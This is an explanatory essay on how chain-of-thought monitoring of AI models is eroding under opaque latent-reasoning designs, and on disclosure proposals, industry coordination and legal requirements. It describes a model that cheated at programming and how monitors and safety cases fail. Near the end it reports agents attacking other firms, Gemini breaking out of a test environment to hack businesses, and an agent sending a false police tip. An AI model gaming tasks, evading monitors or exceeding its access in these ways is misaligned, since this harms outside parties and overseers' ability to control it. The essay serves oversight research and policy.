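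To find out which of the two the email checkpoint is, an investigator could delete its conclusion and change the reason, so that the text says the lawyer works for another firm, then let the agent continue with the earlier vectors unchanged. If the investigator instead keeps the conclusion and changes it from "send the email" to "don't send it", the agent may obey simply because it treats the sentence as an instruction, and the test won't answer the question.

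If the agent sends the email in 18 of 20 runs with the original reason but in only 2 of 20 with the altered one, the stated reason affects the decision. If it sends the email in 18 of 20 runs either way, the reason probably didn't affect the decision. The investigator could confirm this by keeping the checkpoint and swapping in vectors from a run in which the agent decided against sending the email. If the agent now doesn't send the email, the vectors were driving the decision. A paraphrase of the original reason would be a useful control, because an agent might react to any text it didn't write.

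Bakker and Anwar ran a similar exchange on the model that cheated at programming. They gave the retrained model's chains to the original model, which then wrote the code. The original model solved 47.6% of the tasks this way, compared with 12.0% using its own chains. The retrained model solved 48.2% using its own chains. The text of the retrained model's chains evidently had a large effect on the code.

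They also measured which parts of a chain mattered by stopping GPT-OSS-120B after every eight sentences and sampling 32 continuations from each point. A passage counted if it clearly changed the probability of the model's eventual answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only 41.9% of the original model's chains on GPQA Diamond contained such a passage. Compression lowered the figure to 37.4%, and mutual-information training brought it back to 41.9%, though the difference is smaller than the uncertainty. The test can miss reasoning that shifts the answer gradually, so the other chains may still have affected the answer. But many of them may have only explained an answer the model would have given anyway, and the same could easily be true of a checkpoint of one or two sentences.

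## Proposals for disclosure and limits on opaque designs

An investigator can edit an agent's checkpoints only if the developer built the agent to write them. No technical method can make a developer do that, so some researchers want companies to avoid opaque designs, or at least disclose them.

The argument for restraint has several steps, each open to dispute. Readable reasoning gives overseers evidence that nothing else can yet replace, and opaque designs remove it. Companies still have a competitive incentive to adopt those designs, and each one that does makes it easier for the next to follow. The industry could therefore end up with models that nobody can monitor, even if every company would have preferred otherwise.

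### Evidence that is already eroding

OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes how such an argument could work. The developer first shows that the model can't take a dangerous action, such as copying itself to an outside server, without writing out its reasoning, and then shows that a monitor would catch that reasoning. Any dangerous action that the model can take without written reasoning requires a separate argument.

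Written reasoning also persuades people. According to Taylor, it is among the most compelling evidence for convincing decision-makers that they need to act.

But the first half of this safety case is getting weaker even without continuous thoughts. GPT-6 Astra can do half an hour of competition maths without writing anything, and models gain this ability as they get better at predicting text. If the safety case held only until a model could do eight hours of work silently, it would fail after about four doublings from Astra's 30.9 minutes. Those doublings would take about four years at the pace Redwood Research measured, which is roughly one a year, but two more jumps like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra would be more than enough to reach eight hours. draganover notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

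This is a good reason not to rely on restraint alone, but it doesn't make restraint pointless. Astra still couldn't hide a maths problem that it needed to work out in writing, whereas a model that ran a thousand continuous thoughts in a row might be able to. If written reasoning has only a few useful years left, overseers need those years to develop a replacement. Taylor also advises developers to forecast such losses in their risk assessments, so that nobody keeps relying on a safety argument that no longer holds.

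### What could replace it

Overseers of a model with an opaque design can still watch what it does, and its developer can examine its hidden states. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers of internal monitoring: probes on hidden states, a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People then respond to the findings.

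Several layers of monitoring could fail together if they all depend on the same chain of thought. Taylor recommends keeping some sources of evidence out of training, specifically ones that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the sources developers do train on. Simple probes are entering commercial use, but more advanced tools for reading hidden states are still experimental. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* finds no promising backup plan at OpenAI.

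These methods may well improve. Many of the experts Taylor's team interviewed thought that training models to be honest and forthcoming could, with enough effort, become central to oversight. The Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) designs that need written reasoning for long series of steps, until interpretability tools offer similar insight. Schulz likewise accepts a model like Coconut if someone can translate its vectors into a form that a monitor can read.

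On that view, restraint would end once a developer showed that its tools caught as much misbehaviour in a model that reasons in vectors as a monitor catches in a comparable model that reasons in text. The published experiments are far from meeting that standard. In the tests with hints, one probe did little better than guessing on new common-sense questions.

### The price of restraint

Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the pressure on developers as a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models' reasoning readable, but each may switch to opaque designs for fear that rivals will outcompete it.

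Suppose two companies can each save 3 units by switching to an opaque design. Every switch also costs each company 2 units, because accidents with unmonitored models damage the whole industry.

| | B stays readable | B switches |
|---|---|---|
| A stays readable | A 0, B 0 | A −2, B +1 |
| A switches | A +1, B −2 | A −1, B −1 |

A is 1 unit better off if it switches, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore switch and end up worse off than if neither had.

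An agreement to stay readable would help both companies here. If switching saved only 1 unit, neither would want to switch and they wouldn't need an agreement. If it saved 5, both would gain by switching together, and only a government acting for everyone else would have a reason to stop them. Delaney and colleagues argue more generally that the right mechanism, whether a voluntary agreement, a national policy or an international agreement, depends on the size of the monitorability tax. They use the term more broadly than OpenAI does, to compare what a developer gives up for readability with how much readability benefits society.

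Some opacity may be worth accepting. Running a model's layers twice adds as much depth as three or four years of ordinary growth, and developers routinely add layers without much protest. A rule against looping layers could push them towards larger models that are just as deep and cost more to run. A limit on depth would make more sense, but someone would have to decide how much capability justifies how much depth. The Frontier Model Forum offers only an easy example, in which a developer gives up a slight gain in capability because it would make the chain of thought much less legible. A developer would find it harder to turn down a large gain that made the model slightly more difficult to monitor.

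### Rules that outsiders can't check

The first company to adopt an opaque design is likely to take most of the criticism, and the next can cite it as a precedent. Small steps also add up, so if each company doubled the depth of the deepest model already in use, five steps would multiply depth by 32.

A norm against opaque designs would be hard to enforce. Outsiders can't count the layers of a closed model, so a company could break the norm in secret and get the benefit without the criticism. Companies that followed the norm would be at a disadvantage to those that never accepted it. Anyone can check the depth of an open-weight model, but they can also change the model after its release, as Titus did by adding loops to Qwen.

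Delaney and colleagues outline ways to verify compliance with company agreements, national policies and international agreements. They urge governments to prepare for verification now, before anyone knows how large the monitorability tax will be. They also want outside researchers to work on monitoring and controlling new architectures in case efforts to preserve the existing ones fail.

### Whether latent reasoning will take over

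Restraint matters much less if opaque designs never become competitive. For *Loss of Oversight*, UK AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities. They disagreed about whether models that reason in their hidden states would replace models that reason in text. UK AISI warns that such a shift would remove one of the strongest current sources of oversight.

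Published research gives both sides some support. So far, continuous thoughts have performed worse relative to written reasoning in larger models than in smaller ones. But the full-bandwidth transformer has shown modest gains, and companies don't publish every design they try.

The field can also change quickly. Schulz points out that ordinary chatbots led it for only about two years before reasoning models overtook them, and set up prediction markets on whether the leading systems will continue to be reasoning models. Schulz adds that companies might hold back the most capable design, either voluntarily or under government pressure. Whether reasoning models stay in the lead therefore depends partly on whether such restraint works.

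The experts also disagreed about how much overseers could do without written reasoning. Some questioned whether watching a model's actions, and blocking or undoing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. They also disagreed about whether a model that learns in training to support oversight would still do so in real use. Someone optimistic about both might accept latent reasoning with little worry, while someone pessimistic about both has reason to defend written reasoning even if they expect latent reasoning to replace it.

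### Redwood Research's disclosure proposal

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) came out nine days after the first report about Astra's architecture. It sets out what AI companies should disclose but doesn't call for a ban on any design.

Companies would regularly report the opaque serial depth of their models. Each report would show roughly how depth varies across the company's leading models, ideally including the deepest one in significant use and those its staff use most. Independent evaluators would verify the figures without needing to see the architecture. They could interview employees, who would also have a way to report false statements to them.

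Each company would publish how it calculates depth and apply the same method to open-weight models. It could then report a model's depth as a ratio, such as 2.5 times that of a particular open-weight model. Such a figure would have been useful in September, when outsiders had only Pachocki's statement to rely on about the depth of OpenAI's models.

Redwood Research also wants companies to say whether their agents exchange vectors or cache entries, and whether they store shared memories as vectors, because measures of depth may not detect hidden communication between agents.

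Companies could also compare a new design's overall performance gain with its gain when the model doesn't write out its reasoning. Suppose a 10-point overall gain has usually come with a 6-point gain without written reasoning. If a new design adds 10 points overall and 15 without written reasoning, it has probably made silent reasoning easier, beyond what general improvement would explain.

Besides these figures, companies would publish what they know about how architecture and training affect monitorability. About every six months, outside experts would examine the unredacted evidence, check that the company had described it accurately and run their own experiments. They would publish their findings, leaving out trade secrets. A new design or training method that greatly increased depth could trigger an extra review.

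OpenAI accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models during reinforcement learning, and found no clear sign that this had made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research reviewed some of OpenAI's evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, where the reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. This partial endorsement from outside is worth more than OpenAI's own conclusion, because a company has an interest in clearing itself.

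Under the proposal, each company would also publish a policy on opaque designs. The company would say which designs it considers risky, what evidence would show that a design hadn't reduced monitorability, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. It would also disclose roughly how many researchers and how much of its research computing it devotes to such designs, so that outsiders could debate the policy early. It would have to announce any later changes.

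The disclosures would cover general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including models the company never releases. Specialised image generators would be exempt. In December 2026, for example, a company would have to disclose details of an internal prototype that matched the best public model of June. Redwood Research includes prototypes because a company can abandon a design more easily early in development, and because public research would otherwise fall behind.

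Disclosure would reveal some trade secrets, but Redwood Research considers it worthwhile. Rivals could learn something about a model's size from its depth figure. In the earlier 60-layer example, each layer contributed 86 steps. A rival that saw a depth of 10,320 and guessed the model's other dimensions could work out that each token passes through 120 layers, but not whether the model has 120 layers or has 60 and runs them twice. The figures on staff and computing might be more valuable to rivals, because they would show how much a company was investing in an unproven idea.

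These disclosures would reveal a drift towards opaque designs but wouldn't stop it. A company could comply fully and still publish a policy that allowed almost anything. Verifying disclosures through interviews also depends on finding employees who know the design and are willing to contradict their employer.

### What developers have promised

Pachocki describes chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's main bet for checking how its models behave outside training. When OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, it hid the raw chain from users mainly to avoid pressure to make it look good, and secondarily to stop others from training on it. Since then, OpenAI has tried not to supervise the reasoning process. But Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this monitoring less and less.

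He hopes to improve it, partly by combining the chain of thought with readings of hidden states. He also says that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary, and calls for mandatory safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. His essay sets no limit on depth and doesn't commit OpenAI to keeping any particular architecture.

OpenAI's training policy isn't a guarantee either, since the company only "aim[s] to avoid" grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI kept this policy after the accidental grading and said that it was improving its internal processes.

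Employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped write Korbak and colleagues' paper, which asks developers to consider monitorability when they choose how to build and train models. They wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't commit either company. Google DeepMind's researchers also devised the measure of depth that Redwood Research wants companies to report. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has published figures on how well its base models predict text, which give some indication of how much its models can do silently.

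The Frontier Model Forum's advice comes closest to a shared position, but it allows exceptions. The Forum recommends that developers publish monitorability scores and use them in decisions about algorithms, data and architecture. It prefers designs that need written reasoning and advises against training chains of thought to look nice, but both only "all else equal". It also says that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. For example, rewarding individual reasoning steps might improve safety even if it made the chain of thought harder to monitor.

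The Forum also declines to recommend that companies publish raw chains of thought, because public attention could push developers to clean them up. Private reviews like those Redwood Research proposes should create less of that pressure. Neither the Forum's advice nor Pachocki's essay binds a company to keep its models' reasoning readable.

### What the law requires

In the European Union, developers may have to report on their models' monitorability. Korbak and colleagues asked for this reporting, and according to Constantin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes it a filing to the AI Office. The office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on such models. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's own duties also apply to developers that don't sign. A company that reports a fall in monitorability doesn't necessarily have to reverse it.

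The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models since 2 August 2026. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, explains that the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But nothing compels companies to disclose their safety decisions as choices between alternatives. A company could report a low monitorability score without mentioning that it had rejected a more readable design for being slower.

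Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without telling companies what to choose. It would serve much the same purpose as Redwood Research's published policies but give a regulator a common way to compare them. Hungary has gone further and proposed putting EU safety teams inside leading AI companies, where they could presumably check a model's depth directly.

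In the United States, California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models to report certain safety incidents. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) adds that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models that take a lot of computing to train must also publish their safety frameworks. Illinois also requires an independent audit every year. But these laws don't specify how developers must investigate an incident or what evidence they must keep. A company that had deleted its agent's chain of thought, or kept the agent's memory only as vectors, could apparently still report on time that the agent had attacked another firm.

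Cullen O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers shouldn't pursue greater capability if doing so reduces scrutiny. They begin with incidents from 2026. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems, and Google's Gemini broke out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several businesses. Anthropic's agents ran commands on other organisations' servers and sent a false tip to a real police department.

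Readable reasoning could, for example, help show whether the agent believed the false tip or made it up. The message would look the same either way. For a person, that difference usually decides whether a false report is a crime. Nobody can prosecute the agent, but the difference could still matter when a court decides whether the developer took reasonable care, because honest mistakes and invented evidence require different precautions and the developer may have had warning of only one of them.

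Accountability doesn't always depend on an agent's reasons. Under strict liability, a company has to pay for certain kinds of harm even if it was careful, so a victim might win compensation without seeing the agent's chain of thought. That would give developers a reason to prevent harm they can't explain. But compensation comes after the damage, and the worst harms from AI could cost more than any company could pay.

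Readable records can also be used in court against the company that keeps them. A chain of thought in which an agent plans an attack is useful to anyone who sues the agent's developer, whereas a series of vectors is much harder to use as evidence. Unless the law requires developers to keep readable records, or lets courts hold missing ones against them, a careful developer takes on a legal risk that a less careful rival avoids.
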